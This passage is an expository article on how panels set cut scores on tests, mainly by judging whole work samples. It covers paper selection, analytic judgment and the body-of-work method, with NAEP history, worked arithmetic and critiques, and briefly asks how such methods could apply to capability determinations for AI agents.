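# Setting cut scores by judging whole work samples, in education and for AI agents

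## Cut scores and why some panels judge whole pieces of work

A cut score is the point on a score scale that separates one performance level from the next. Testing agencies use cut scores to turn a number into a decision, such as whether a candidate may practise medicine, or a description, such as whether a pupil reads at a Proficient level. Choosing this point is usually called standard setting, a small specialism within educational measurement. Most standard-setting methods use a group of judges, or panelists, and differ mainly in what the panelists look at.

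Suppose a state gives its eighth-graders a writing test of four essays. Trained raters score each essay from 0 to 6, so a pupil's total runs from 0 to 24. To report three performance levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, the state needs three cut scores. If they are 9, 15 and 20, a pupil with 14 points is Basic, a pupil with 15 is Proficient, and anyone under 9 is below Basic. Before anyone can choose the cut scores, someone has to write level descriptions, which state what work at each level shows. Proficient writing, for instance, might be described as taking a clear position and supporting it with relevant detail. The panelists then have to find the totals at which pupils' writing begins to fit each description. The raters have not already done this, because a rater who gives an essay 4 points out of 6 isn't judging whether a total of 15 is Proficient.

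The three labels come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US federal survey of what schoolchildren know and can do. *A History of NAEP Achievement Levels* (Bourque, 2009) recounts how the survey's policy board, created by a 1988 law, settled on three levels. States wanted to know about pupils at the top and bottom of the range as well as those near a single pass mark, and Albert Shanker, then president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped persuade the board to use more than one level. Levels also make results easier to understand. For example, Hambleton writes in *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process* that a two-point rise in NAEP's average mathematics score means little to most readers. A rise from 30% to 35% in the share of pupils at the Proficient level is meaningful to them, provided that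 "Proficient" is clearly described.

Panels are fairly large and deliberately mixed. Hambleton says a state test panel usually has 15 to 20 members. According to the National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017), each of NAEP's mathematics and reading panels in 1992 was to have 20 main members: 11 teachers, 3 other educators and 6 members of the general public. The panel recommends a cut score, which a board or agency with legal authority then adopts, changes or rejects (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004, *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*).

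Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, say there are no "true" cut scores for a perfect panel to find. In 1978 the researcher Gene Glass attacked the setting of cut scores as arbitrary. Rogers and Ricker (2006), in *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores*, summarise the reply from several specialists that cut scores are arbitrary in that they rest on judgment, as does most of education, but need not be capricious. That reply seems right, but if no true value exists to check against, the defence of a cut score has to rest on how the panel worked and on whether a second, similar panel would set about the same score. Hambleton treats a failure to reproduce the score as a serious loss of validity.

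### Estimating how a barely qualified examinee would do

The most popular of the older methods goes back to William Angoff in 1971. Panelists picture an examinee who only just belongs in the higher of two levels. For each test item, they estimate the chance that this examinee, or the proportion of a group of such examinees, would answer correctly. The organisers add up each panelist's estimates to get the expected number of right answers, then average these sums across the panel. *Measured Measures* (2000), a guide to local assessment in Maine's schools, gives an example with three judges and a five-item social studies test. The fifteen estimates range from 50% to 100% and add up to 1,210, and dividing by 15 gives a cut score of 81%, or about four items out of five. The example contains an easy mistake. The judges think of pupils who meet the standard, but the method calls for pupils who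 barely meet it. Typical Proficient pupils do better than borderline ones, so the cut score will tend to come out too high.

The method has several advantages for a long multiple-choice test. According to the National Academies, NAEP chose it in 1992 because it was straightforward, could be adapted to many kinds of item, and gave stable results with relatively small standard errors. Panelists can also make their judgments before any pupil has taken the test.

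Guessing how an imaginary person would do on a test item is an odd task for a teacher. Radwan and Rogers, in *A Critical Analysis of the Body of Work Method for Setting Cut-Scores*, note that it isn't part of panelists' daily work, and Zieky and Perie recommend checking the estimates against how real test takers did. The task is even harder with long essays, portfolios and projects. These have no single right answer, only better and worse responses, so "the chance of getting it right" has no clear meaning.

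The guide *Measured Measures* has judges estimate the chance that a pupil earns all 4 points on a four-point question, then multiplies the average chance by 4. In its example, nine estimates total 725, which averages 81% and gives 3.2 points, but the guide prints the average as 0.73 and the result as 2.9. A more serious problem is that the chance of full marks does not give an expected score. If 81% of pupils earn 4 points, the average is 3.8 when the rest earn 3 and 3.2 when they earn nothing. A sounder method has panelists estimate the borderline examinee's expected score directly, but they must then imagine an essay that nobody has written and grade it.

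Averaging also helps less with portfolios, because they contain few items. *Measured Measures* advises having as many items and judges as possible, so that no single item or judge can pull the cut score far. In a portfolio of three projects, one bad guess makes up a third of a panelist's cut score. Setting several cut scores makes the task harder, since the panelist has to keep a separate imaginary examinee in mind for each.

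### Items or work, one question or the whole

The alternative is to give the panelists real work. In the essay example, they would read pupils' essays and say which level description each one fits. The organisers know each pupil's total score. If nearly every panelist puts the essays of pupils with 17 points in Proficient and those of pupils with 12 points in Basic, the cut score lies somewhere in between, and the remaining task is to narrow that range. Panelists who judge whole work classify something they can see, instead of predicting how absent pupils would do on each item.

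Hambleton sorts methods by what panelists judge. In some, such as Angoff's, they judge test material. In paper selection, analytic judgment and body of work, they judge examinees' work. He has separate categories for methods based on patterns of scores and for methods based on judgments about the examinees themselves, such as having teachers say which of their own pupils are Proficient. Other writers group the methods differently. *Measured Measures* puts judging pupils and judging their work under one heading. It also gives "bookmark" as another name for body of work, whereas Hambleton lists bookmark among the methods in which panelists judge test material.

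The usual argument for having panelists judge work samples is that the task is realistic. Abbott (2006) argues in *Setting Cut-Scores for Complex Performance Assessments* that teachers evaluate pupils' work all the time and hardly ever speculate about the difficulty of items. This is persuasive up to a point, but a familiar task can still produce a poor cut score. The argument also applies less well to the 30% of a NAEP panel who came from the general public, most of whom have presumably never marked an essay. A practical drawback is that panelists cannot start until examinees have taken the test and raters have scored it.

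When panelists set cut scores from real work, they can judge a test one question at a time or judge everything an examinee produced as a whole. Abbott, following the measurement researchers Barbara Plake and Ronald Hambleton, calls these the analytic component approach and the holistic full-test approach. In the first, panelists find a cut score for each question, and the organisers add these up. In the second, panelists place the whole test in a level, so the cut score is already a total score.

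The choice matters most for uneven work. A pupil whose four essays earn 5, 5, 5 and 1 has a total of 16, which is Proficient if the cut score is 15. Panelists who work question by question never consider those four results together, while panelists who read all four essays have to decide whether the three good ones make up for the bad one. Letting strength in one part offset weakness in another is called compensatory judgment. Zieky and Perie think that it often makes sense in school subjects, but not in a test for English learners, where reading very well should not make up for being unable to speak. Question-by-question judging also lets high marks offset low ones once the organisers add the separate cut scores into one total, but no panelist has looked at the combination and approved it.

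### Paper selection, body of work and analytic judgment

According to the National Academies, five methods were in common use in the 1980s. Panelists judged items in three and groups of examinees in two. None had panelists classify samples of work. That changed because tests began to include more questions that examinees answer in their own words and, as Cizek and colleagues describe, testing programmes began to want several performance levels instead of one pass mark.

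NAEP's writing assessment was an early case. In July 1992 American College Testing, the contractor, held a five-day meeting of 66 panelists to propose achievement levels for grades 4, 8 and 12. The abstract of its report, *Description of Writing Achievement Levels-Setting Process and Proposed Achievement Level Definitions*, lists a "paper selection process" among the steps. In paper selection, panelists pick out the pieces of work on the borderline of a level, though Hambleton uses the term more loosely, for sorting work into levels. According to the National Academies, this round of NAEP meetings was also the first in which panelists had formal written level descriptions. These were at least as important for judging work as the new procedure, because panelists need a written description to match an essay against.

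Education Week (1993) covered a report whose researchers compared NAEP's 1992 results with teachers' ratings, other tests and state assessments. In all but one comparison, more pupils reached the levels on the other evidence than on NAEP. The researchers urged NAEP to drop its method, which for mathematics and reading was Angoff's. The finding is good evidence that the cut scores were high relative to other measures, but weaker evidence against judging items, since demanding level descriptions could have had the same effect. NAEP kept the approach. NCES, the federal statistics centre that administers the survey, records that a modified Angoff process produced the 1998 writing levels. In the field trials for that year, panelists still did paper selection, but as an exercise before they rated items.

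The body of work method began outside NAEP. Radwan and Rogers trace its first use to Maine in 1993, and later versions to Massachusetts and New Hampshire. Panelists read everything that one examinee did on the test, from multiple-choice answers to essays, and assign the whole collection to a level. The National Center on Educational Outcomes has described one state's use of the method for alternate assessments, the tests that US states must offer to pupils with disabilities who cannot take the general one. These assessments often have unusual formats, so methods that need a list of ordinary items are hard to apply to them.

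Analytic judgment came last. Abbott cites Plake and Hambleton's work on it from 1998 onward, including a trial on Pennsylvania's grade 8 mathematics test. Panelists sort real answers to one question at a time into finely divided levels. For that test's multiple-choice items, which suited the older kind of judgment, panelists still predicted how typical pupils would answer.

### The question for AI agents

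An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A task that takes it hours may produce one software project or research report, along with a transcript, the full record of its messages, actions and tool results. Such a task has no bank of items to which panelists could attach probabilities. Developers and regulators still have to make capability determinations, which means deciding whether a system has reached a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which they require further safeguards. A capability threshold resembles a level description, so a method that classifies whole outputs seems a natural candidate for making these determinations. However, a cut score is a point on a score scale. Schools take such a scale for granted, but a long agentic task may have none finer than success or failure.

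## Paper selection: picking the work that sits on the borderline

Paper selection sets a cut score for one question at a time. Panelists look for the few answers that only just deserve the higher level, rather than sorting every answer as they would in analytic judgment. The organisers then look up the scores those answers earned.

### The procedure and the arithmetic

Panelists begin by agreeing on what borderline work looks like. The level descriptions are too broad to settle this, because the one for Proficient covers everything from the Proficient cut score up to the Advanced one. Bourque explains that NAEP panels draft borderline descriptions, which keep only what a pupil needs to move up from the level below. Discussing these descriptions may matter more than writing them down, since NAEP's 1996 science panels wrote them but reported understanding the borderline no better than earlier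 panels that had written nothing.

The organisers then hand each panelist a packet of answers to one question. Raters have already scored the answers, but the papers don't show the scores. Panelists pick the one or two papers that best represent the borderline of each level. *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing Interim Report* (Loomis, Hanick and colleagues, 2000) describes a typical packet from a 1997 trial. It held 51 papers on three writing topics, with three papers at every score point. Panelists could check the scores on a separate sheet after making their picks.

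The cut score for the question is the average score of the papers the judges pick. In the invented example below, raters score an essay from 0 to 6, and five judges each pick two papers at the Proficient borderline.

| Judge | Scores of the two papers picked | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| E | 4, 3 | 3.5 |

The ten scores add up to 31, so the cut score is 3.1. The panel then repeats the exercise for the other questions, and the organisers add up the results, weighting them if some questions count for more. If the other three essays in the test give 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2, the total is 14.9 out of 24, so a pupil needs 15 points to be Proficient.

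No essay can score 3.1, so if this essay were the whole test, a pupil would need a 4 to pass. Yet eight of the ten papers the judges picked as just good enough scored 3 or less. The fraction is useful only when the organisers add it to others.

The judges' averages also have a standard deviation of about 0.42, and dividing by the square root of five gives a rough standard error of 0.19. If the other essays have similar errors and a judge who is strict on one essay is equally strict on the rest, the errors add up to about 0.75 points on the four-essay total. This estimate covers only the choice of judges, and a different packet of papers could move the cut score further.

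Some versions use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of papers. Raters usually learn a scoring scale from benchmark papers, which are answers that illustrate each score point, and judges can look for the borderline among these. *Setting Standards for Constructed Response Tests* (Faggen, 1994) lists a "Benchmark Method" among four approaches that specialists at the Educational Testing Service had used for teacher certification tests. An advantage of benchmark papers is that experienced raters have usually agreed on their scores. However, each paper is typical of its score point, and the borderline may well fall between two of them. If there is only one benchmark per score point, picking a paper amounts to picking a whole-number score.

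### Written answers and short questions in NAEP

In 1992 NAEP used paper selection for its whole writing assessment. American College Testing (ACT) used a similar method, boundary exemplars, for the longest answers in mathematics and reading, which raters scored on a four-point scale. For each question, panelists read 20 to 25 real answers and picked one or two papers at the borderline of each level. The same panelists made Angoff estimates for the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which raters marked right or wrong, so one group set the same levels on the same scale in two ways.

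The two sets of cut scores were far apart. The table gives some of the figures from the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), with the share of pupils who would reach each cut score in brackets.

| Grade, subject and level | Right-or-wrong questions (Angoff) | Extended answers (boundary exemplars) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics, Basic | 210.4 (61%) | 266.5 (6%) |
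| Grade 4 reading, Basic | 190.6 (78%) | 281.1 (3%) |
| Grade 12 reading, Proficient | 293.6 (48%) | 362.6 (1%) |
| Grade 12 mathematics, Advanced | 366.2 (2%) | 388.0 (0.2%) |

The extended answers gave the higher cut score in all 18 comparisons, by 22 to 96 points, on a scale where pupils' scores within a grade have a standard deviation of about 40. In grade 4 reading, the Basic cut score from extended answers was higher than the Advanced cut score from the other questions, which was 259.9.

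We can't tell from this study whether paper selection caused the gap, because the method and the type of question changed together. The type of question probably accounts for some of it, since multiple-choice and short-answer questions produced different cut scores even though panelists used Angoff's method for both. In grade 4 mathematics, the Basic cut score was 190.8 from multiple-choice questions and 218.3 from short-answer ones, although the two Proficient cut scores were almost identical. ACT's other possible explanations included an unlucky sample of papers, higher expectations for written work and too little training, but it couldn't choose between them.

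Evaluators from the National Academy of Education advised NAEP's board not to report results by level until someone could explain the gap between the two kinds of cut score. The board took a weighted average of the two instead. In mathematics the extended answers seem to have had very little weight, since the panels' final Basic cut score for grade 4 was 212.8, barely above the 210.4 from the other questions alone. They had more influence in grade 4 reading, where the final figure was 207.0. Averaging produced a usable number but did not reconcile two very different ideas of Basic work. Edward Haertel, a Stanford professor who sat on the board, wrote in 2001 that better feedback to panelists had narrowed such gaps without closing them. He thought that different kinds of question might legitimately need different standards. According to the National Academies, there was still no definitive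 explanation for the gap in 2017.

### The 1992 writing levels and what came after

The writing panel worked only with papers, and ACT's *Description of Writing Achievement Levels-Setting Process and Proposed Achievement Level Definitions* called the results "logical and consistent" across grades and levels. In grade 8, the cut scores put 85% of pupils at or above Basic, 54.4% at or above Proficient and 0.1% at Advanced.

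Loomis and colleagues later had 15 panelists in Iowa set cut scores for the same grade from the same 1992 data, using two methods in which panelists estimated the scores of borderline pupils. The two methods put 9.0% and 14.9% of pupils at or above Proficient. The researchers themselves call the comparison loose. The 1992 meeting lasted five days instead of two, had a national panel, used different level descriptions and included two 50-minute topics that the trial left out. Even so, paper selection gave a much lower Proficient cut score here, whereas in mathematics and reading it had been associated with much higher ones. I don't expect any correction for a general bias in the method to work, because the differences run in both directions.

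The data also caused problems. ACT ran its research for the 1998 levels partly to find out whether the problems of the 1992 writing assessment would recur. Raters had used a six-point scale, but ACT had to work with persuasive essays rescaled to five points. Each topic also had its own scoring guide, which didn't necessarily match the newer level descriptions. Panelists in the 1997 trial struggled to reconcile the scoring guides with the scores of some papers in their packets. This is a serious problem for paper selection because the cut score is made up entirely of those scores.

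From 1994 onward NAEP's panels rated items in every subject, and the 1998 levels replaced the cut scores proposed for writing in 1992. Paper selection became part of the training, where it was meant to give panelists a shared idea of the borderline, teach them the scoring guides and show them how pupils actually write. The full 1998 study, reported in *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing* (Loomis and Hanick, 2000), included a similar "Paper Classification Exercise" in more than three days of preparation. A wrongly scored paper does much less harm in training, since no cut score depends on it directly.

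### Why a few papers can mislead

The packet may hold hardly any papers near the borderline. The 1992 mathematics and reading panels read random samples of answers, and if few pupils do well on a question, a random sample of 24 may contain nothing close to Advanced. This happened in a related exercise in the 1997 trial, where panelists reviewed whole test booklets near their cut scores. None of the 100 randomly drawn booklets scored high enough for Advanced. Panelists who must pick a paper will take the nearest one available. If they all take the same one, they will agree perfectly only because they had so little to choose from. Choosing equal numbers of papers at each score point helps, though three papers per point is still a small choice.

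Coarse score scales make this worse. On a four-point scale, if half the panel moves its picks up by one point, the cut score rises by 0.5, a sixth of the range. Adding two questions together can still leave the scale coarse. In the booklet exercise, two essays gave a maximum of 12 points, so neighbouring totals were more than 8 percentage points apart. ACT normally showed panelists booklets within 2 percentage points of the cut score, but had to widen this to 4 here.

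Scoring errors carry over into the cut score. Suppose one of judge B's papers in the invented example earned a 4 from a lenient rater but deserved a 3. Correcting it lowers the cut score from 3.1 to 3.0. If all five judges had picked that paper, the correction would lower the cut score by 0.5. Adding judges therefore doesn't average out a scoring error when they choose the same papers, and a standard error based on differences between judges won't reflect it.

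Like any question-by-question method, paper selection doesn't show panelists one pupil's whole work. Adding up the borderline scores for each topic can also push the cut scores apart. Suppose one pupil in ten can write an essay at the Advanced borderline or better on any given topic. Unless the same pupils do so every time, fewer than one in ten will average that score over four topics, so the Advanced total is harder to reach than any single choice of paper suggests. The Basic total is easier to reach, because few pupils do badly on every topic. The 1992 grade 8 writing results, with 85% at Basic and 0.1% at Advanced, fit this pattern, though they could have other causes.

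### When there are only a few long tasks

Hambleton considers paper selection suitable for performance assessments, in which examinees produce extended work, but adds that nobody had yet fully validated any of the methods for such tests. These tests can be short. In NAEP's writing test, each pupil wrote two pieces, with 25 minutes for each, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *National Assessment of Educational Progress Achievement Levels* (2001). ACT worried that even the 20 topics in a grade's full pool were too few for a normal panel to set stable cut scores, until simulations of one item-rating method suggested otherwise.

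When an assessment has only two or three tasks, or is a portfolio, Angoff-style estimates rest on very few guesses. Paper selection bases every judgment on work that someone produced, though a strange task will still distort the result because the method doesn't add tasks. Panelists can also quickly set aside clearly weak or clearly excellent answers and spend their time on the doubtful ones, which matters when a single answer takes an hour to read. Since each question has its own cut score, a programme can give each task to specialists in that subject.

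With this method, anyone who thinks the Proficient cut score is too low can also read the papers that the panel picked and say what is wrong with them, which is hard to do with an average of estimated probabilities. Because only a few papers determine the cut score, the organisers can easily have a second group of raters rescore all of them, without seeing the first scores, before anyone adopts the result.

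## Analytic judgment: sorting answers one question at a time

In paper selection, a panelist selects only one or two papers per level, and the rest of the packet has no effect on the cut score. Analytic judgment, Barbara Plake and Ronald Hambleton's method, also works one question at a time, but panelists judge every paper in the packet.

### How the sorting works

The organisers choose about 50 answers to a question, covering the whole range of scores, and remove the pupils' names and scores. Each panelist, working alone, sorts the answers into 12 categories, with low, medium and high categories in each of four levels. Plake and Hambleton's levels were Novice, Apprentice, Proficient and Advanced. The level descriptions ranged from a "minimal" understanding of rudimentary concepts at Novice to a "broad and in-depth" understanding of complex ones at Advanced.

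Panelists then compare their placements and discuss the answers they disagree about. They may change their own placements but don't have to reach a consensus. They go on to the next question with the papers in a different order, so that a paper's place in the pile doesn't affect every judgment of it.

A question's Proficient cut score depends on only two of the twelve categories, high Apprentice and low Proficient, which meet at the Proficient boundary. The organisers average the real scores of all the answers in these two categories, counting an answer once for each panelist who put it there. They then add up the cut scores for all the questions.

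Panelists don't have to find work exactly on the borderline, because the cut score is the average score of papers just below the borderline and papers just above it. But that average depends on the mix of papers. Suppose panelists put every paper with a score of 2 into high Apprentice and every paper with a 3 into low Proficient. With ten papers of each kind, the cut score is 2.5. With five 2s and fifteen 3s, it is 2.75, although the panelists' standards haven't changed.

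### The Pennsylvania trial

Plake and Hambleton tried the method on Pennsylvania's grade 8 mathematics test, and Abbott reprints their figures. All pupils answered the same 75 multiple-choice items and two written questions, plus further items and two more written questions that varied from pupil to pupil. The trial covered the 75 common items and all four written questions.

The 14 panelists, 11 mathematics teachers and 3 school administrators, worked in four groups of three or four. After training and a practice session, each group received 50 pupils' papers. For each multiple-choice item, panelists said whether a typical pupil in each category would get it right. They then sorted the written answers.

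The table shows the results for the first common question, which raters had scored from 1 to 4. The number of placements behind each cut score is in brackets.

| Level | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | 1.27 (22) | 1.28 (46) | 1.27 (55) | 1.30 (10) | 1.28 |
| Proficient | 2.27 (37) | 2.53 (32) | 2.68 (28) | 2.30 (20) | 2.44 |
| Advanced | 3.13 (16) | 3.69 (18) | 3.91 (24) | 3.29 (21) | 3.54 |

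The Advanced figure for all groups is the mean of the group averages, weighted by each group's number of placements. The weighted values are 50.08, 66.42, 93.84 and 69.09, which total 279.43, and dividing by the 79 placements gives 3.54. The published table describes the bracketed numbers as papers, but they must be placements, because they go as high as 86 on other questions and a group had only 50 papers. If all 14 panelists sorted 50 papers each, they made 700 placements on this question, and the Advanced cut score used 11% of them.

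The groups agree almost perfectly about Apprentice, but this is weak evidence of a shared standard. An average of 1.28 means most of the borderline answers had the lowest possible score, so the groups had little room to disagree. At Advanced the groups are up to 0.78 points apart, about a quarter of the distance from 1 to 4. A typical borderline answer had a 3 in group A and a 4 in group C. Since 4 is the maximum, group C's cut score leaves almost no room to distinguish barely Advanced answers from excellent ones.

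Group C was also the strictest on the other common question, with an Advanced cut score of 3.95 against group A's 3.19, so adding up the questions doesn't cancel out a group's strictness. The 3.19 may be unreliable, because group A's results for the two questions are otherwise identical, including the numbers of placements. This looks like a copying error.

Some cut scores were based on very few placements. On one of the questions that varied between pupils, group D's Apprentice cut score was 2.00, based on three placements, and its Proficient cut score was 1.72, based on 21, so a pupil would need a better answer to be Apprentice than to be Proficient.

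The final cut scores combine the written and multiple-choice parts. In the table below, the written part is the final cut score minus the multiple-choice part.

| Level | Multiple choice (75 items) | Four written questions | Final cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | 24.21 | 5.82 | 30.03 |
| Proficient | 46.11 | 8.80 | 54.91 |
| Advanced | 65.57 | 12.46 | 78.03 |

The published averages for the separate questions add up to exactly 30.03 for Apprentice, but to 55.14 and 78.30 for the other two levels. The small differences don't matter much, and 78.03 may be 78.30 with two digits swapped.

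More important, at least 80% of each final cut score comes from the multiple-choice part, where panelists judged no pupils' work. The groups' multiple-choice cut scores for Apprentice ranged from 19.50 to 28.13, a difference larger than the written part's entire contribution. We can therefore learn something from the trial about how panelists sort written answers, but its final cut scores come mostly from an Angoff-style exercise.

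### Abbott's criticisms

Plake and Hambleton reported a high level of agreement within and between groups. Abbott objects that they published no standard error and no figures for how consistently each panelist rated or how reliably panelists agreed. She also thinks the differences between groups were large enough to produce markedly different cut scores.

The group results give a rough estimate of the missing standard error. The four Advanced cut scores in the first table have a standard deviation of 0.36, so their average has a standard error of about 0.18. The same calculation gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the Apprentice cut score on the multiple-choice part. Hambleton recommends comparing independent subpanels in this way as an inexpensive check on whether another panel would set a similar standard. He warns that subpanels are smaller than the panels he would use to set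 real cut scores, and the groups here had only three or four members.

Abbott also regrets that nobody could compare the results with Pennsylvania's own cut scores, because the panelists had rated only part of the test. Agreement between the two methods would have given more confidence than either does alone. Plake and Hambleton also did not explain how they chose the panelists, who were all teachers or administrators.

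Her main criticism is that the multiple-choice part relies on imagined pupils, which brings back the problem that judging real work was meant to solve. Yes-or-no answers add a distortion. If a typical Advanced pupil has a 60% chance on each of the 75 items, the expected score is 45, but a panelist who says "yes" whenever success is more likely than not will predict 75. If a typical Novice has a 40% chance, the expected score is 30, but the same panelist will predict zero. Abbott cites research by Mark Reckase and Luz Bay in which the yes-or-no method set the bottom cut scores lower than panelists intended and the top ones higher.

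She accepts that the method has strengths. Reading real answers is a familiar task for teachers, and it can keep panelists from setting cut scores that are far too high or too low. The procedure is easy to explain, and anyone can work out the result on a pocket calculator. It may also need less preparation than the body-of-work method, because nobody has to choose papers beforehand to illustrate each level, although the organisers still have to find and copy many legible papers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the panelists rated their satisfaction with the method 3.2 on average and their confidence in the cut scores 3.4.

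Abbott also cites the measurement specialist Gregory Cizek's worry that group discussion and information about pupils' actual performance lead panelists to accept current achievement instead of asking for more. This risk is hard to separate from the benefit she sees in real work, because the papers that stop a panel from demanding the impossible also show it what pupils do now.

Most of her objections are to the trial, and a better study could answer them. Organisers could recruit a larger and more representative panel, calculate standard errors, have the panel rate the whole test and handle the multiple-choice items differently. The differences between groups at Advanced are a more serious problem for the method itself, because panelists there were sorting real answers using the same level descriptions. Abbott wants to see the results repeated with panels of 20 or more.

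### Doctors, nurses and language raters

Later researchers used the method where there were no multiple-choice items. Health professionals who trained in other languages can take the Occupational English Test to show that their English is good enough to work in Australia. In its speaking part, candidates act out a consultation with a patient, and language teachers score the recording. Pill and McNamara (2016), in *How much is enough*, asked clinicians rather than language specialists to set the cut scores. Their panels had 13 doctors, 18 nurses and 8 physiotherapists.

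The researchers reduced the 12 categories to seven by merging the two highest, the two lowest, and each pair that met at a boundary. Each merged boundary pair became a "between" category. Each panelist imagined being the candidate's supervisor and rated the communication in a whole performance, ignoring clinical knowledge. The panels discussed four to six recordings at a workshop, and panelists then rated another 20 on their own. Each cut score was the average score of the recordings in one "between" category, on a scale from 1 to 5.33.

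For medicine, the cut scores were 4.05, 4.34 and 4.73, with 4.34 as the pass mark. They were based on 18, 84 and 42 placements respectively. The physiotherapists placed so few recordings near the bottom that the researchers couldn't calculate the lowest cut score for physiotherapy.

The reliability of the panels' ratings was between 0.89 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. This is good, but reliability here measures how dependably a panel told stronger performances from weaker ones, and two panels can both do this well and still set different pass marks.

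Pill and McNamara then compared how the clinicians and the language raters ranked the same recordings. They counted a recording as clearly out of order if the clinicians' ranking placed it beside recordings from a grade at least two steps away. This happened with 4 of 26 recordings in medicine, 6 of 25 in nursing and 3 of 24 in physiotherapy. They concluded that trained language raters could stand in for clinicians. Clinicians could then set the standard once and leave routine scoring to people who are easier to recruit.

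The finding has limits. With only four grades, a difference of one grade is a fairly large disagreement to overlook. The raters also used new criteria that the research team had expanded to include what clinicians value, so the result doesn't show that any language teacher would be an adequate judge. Pill and McNamara say it is unclear how far the clinicians managed to ignore their professional knowledge, and whether the two groups were judging the same thing.

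The difficulty is clearer in individual recordings than in the rankings. All three doctors who rated one medical recording called it "not yet competent", but its score from the language raters was 4.56, well above the pass mark. Another recording scored 4.19 and would fail, although 12 of the 13 doctors placed it on the borderline or higher.

In a sample of 30 candidates from each profession, the number who passed fell from 20 to 16 in medicine and from 15 to 13 in nursing, and stayed at 23 in physiotherapy. The criteria and the cut scores changed together, so we can't tell which caused the fall.

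Nurses set lower cut scores than doctors at every grade. The medicine panel was also stricter than the nursing panel on the writing test (Knoch, Elder and colleagues, 2017, *Towards improved quality of written patient records*). Fewer candidates would pass under the new writing standards. The same pattern on two tests suggests that the professions expect different things, and that a panel's membership matters as much as its method.

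### When to sort question by question

Hambleton says the choice of method should depend on the mix of questions, the time available, earlier experience with the method and evidence of its validity. Question-by-question sorting suits tests whose questions are largely independent. Panelists read 50 answers to the same problem in a row, so they can compare them directly, and a brilliant answer elsewhere in the test doesn't make a poor one look better. If the test changes, the organisers need a new cut score only for the new questions. The method also works when pupils answer different sets of questions, as in Pennsylvania, where panelists could not have compared complete tests on equal terms.

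Analytic judgment is a poor choice when the quality of the work lies in how the parts fit together. In *How Valid are Domain Experts' Judgments of Workplace Communication*, Davidson (2018) asked 18 health professionals to judge referral letters from the same English test. A minority let the candidate's clinical competence sway them. The features that mattered to the judges included the letter's organisation and whether the writer had recognised its audience, which are both qualities of the whole letter.

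Suppose a test splits such a letter into the patient's history, the findings and the request, and panelists sort each part separately. All three parts might be Proficient even though the urgent request comes at the end and is unconnected to the history. Nobody on the panel would see this, and the letter would be rated Proficient against the sum of the three cut scores.

The clinicians avoided this problem by judging whole performances, which shows that sorting and averaging work with units larger than a single question. The body-of-work method, which Radwan and Rogers describe as holistic, extends this to the whole test. But a larger unit helps only if the scores reflect the same qualities as the panelists' judgments. If raters score a letter's three parts and ignore how they fit together, a coherent letter and a muddled one can both earn 12 points. Panelists may put the two letters in different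 levels, but no cut score can separate them.

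## The body-of-work method, from folders to a cut score

In the body-of-work method, panelists choose a level for each pupil's whole test, and the organisers work out the cut score from how those levels change as total scores rise. Kingston, Kahl, Sweeney and Bay set out the procedure in a 2001 book chapter, and Radwan and Rogers describe it step by step. Their main example is Massachusetts's grade 8 mathematics test, which had six longer questions worth up to 4 points each, five short-answer questions and 21 multiple-choice items, for 50 points in total.

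### Preparing the panel

The level descriptions come first. Policymakers name the levels and write a general statement about each. Teachers and university staff in the subject then describe in more detail what pupils at each level can do. In Massachusetts, a Proficient pupil shows a solid understanding of challenging material, while a pupil at Needs Improvement, the level below, shows a partial understanding and solves some simple problems.

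The 12 panels that set Massachusetts's cut scores had 209 members between them. About half were classroom teachers, a fifth were school administrators, and most of the others came from business and higher education.

Panelists take the test and mark their own answers in private. In Massachusetts they tended not to do this before the meeting, so Radwan and Rogers recommend making it the first step of training. The panel then goes through the questions, the scoring guides and the level descriptions, and practises on a training folder of five pupils' tests. Each panelist ranks the five by quality, compares the ranking with the organisers' and puts each test into a level, and the group discusses the differences. The panel needs both exercises because panelists can agree on the ranking and still disagree about where each level begins.

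### The folders

Most of the preparation goes into sorting pupils' tests into folders by total score. A pinpointing folder holds 20 tests, five at each of four neighbouring scores, such as 46, 45, 44 and 43. The folders run from the top score down to roughly what a pupil could get by guessing. Kingston and colleagues put that at a quarter of the multiple-choice items plus one point for each constructed-response question. For the Massachusetts test this comes to about 11 points, counting only the six longer questions. The 40 scores from 11 to 50 would fill ten folders with 200 tests, the same number as in Radwan and Rogers's illustration. The organisers leave out uneven tests, such as one with strong written answers and weak multiple-choice ones, to simplify the panelists' task.

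Three tests from each pinpointing folder go into a range-finding folder: the best-looking test at the pinpointing folder's highest score and the two worst-looking at its lowest. Ten pinpointing folders give 30 tests spread over the whole score range. The five tests in the training folder also come from these 30, so panelists have already seen them when range-finding begins.

### Range-finding and the two-thirds rule

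In range-finding, each panelist independently sorts the 30 tests into levels. The organisers show the panel how everyone voted, and the panelists discuss the results and vote again. The organisers use the second votes to decide which pinpointing folders the panel should read in full.

If more than two thirds of the panelists agree about a folder's three tests, the folder lies well inside a level, and nobody needs to read the rest of it. Otherwise, the folder probably contains a cut score. The grade 8 mathematics panel had 16 members, so agreement required at least 11 votes. The table shows votes near the top of the scale.

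| Folder | Test | Advanced | Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best at highest score | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | Worst at lowest score | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Worst at lowest score | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | Best at highest score | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Worst at lowest score | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | Worst at lowest score | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | Best at highest score | 4 | 12 |

Every test in folder 1 has enough votes to count as Advanced. More than two thirds of the panel also put all three tests from folder 3 in Proficient. No test in folder 2 got more than 10 votes for either level, so the panel then read the whole folder.

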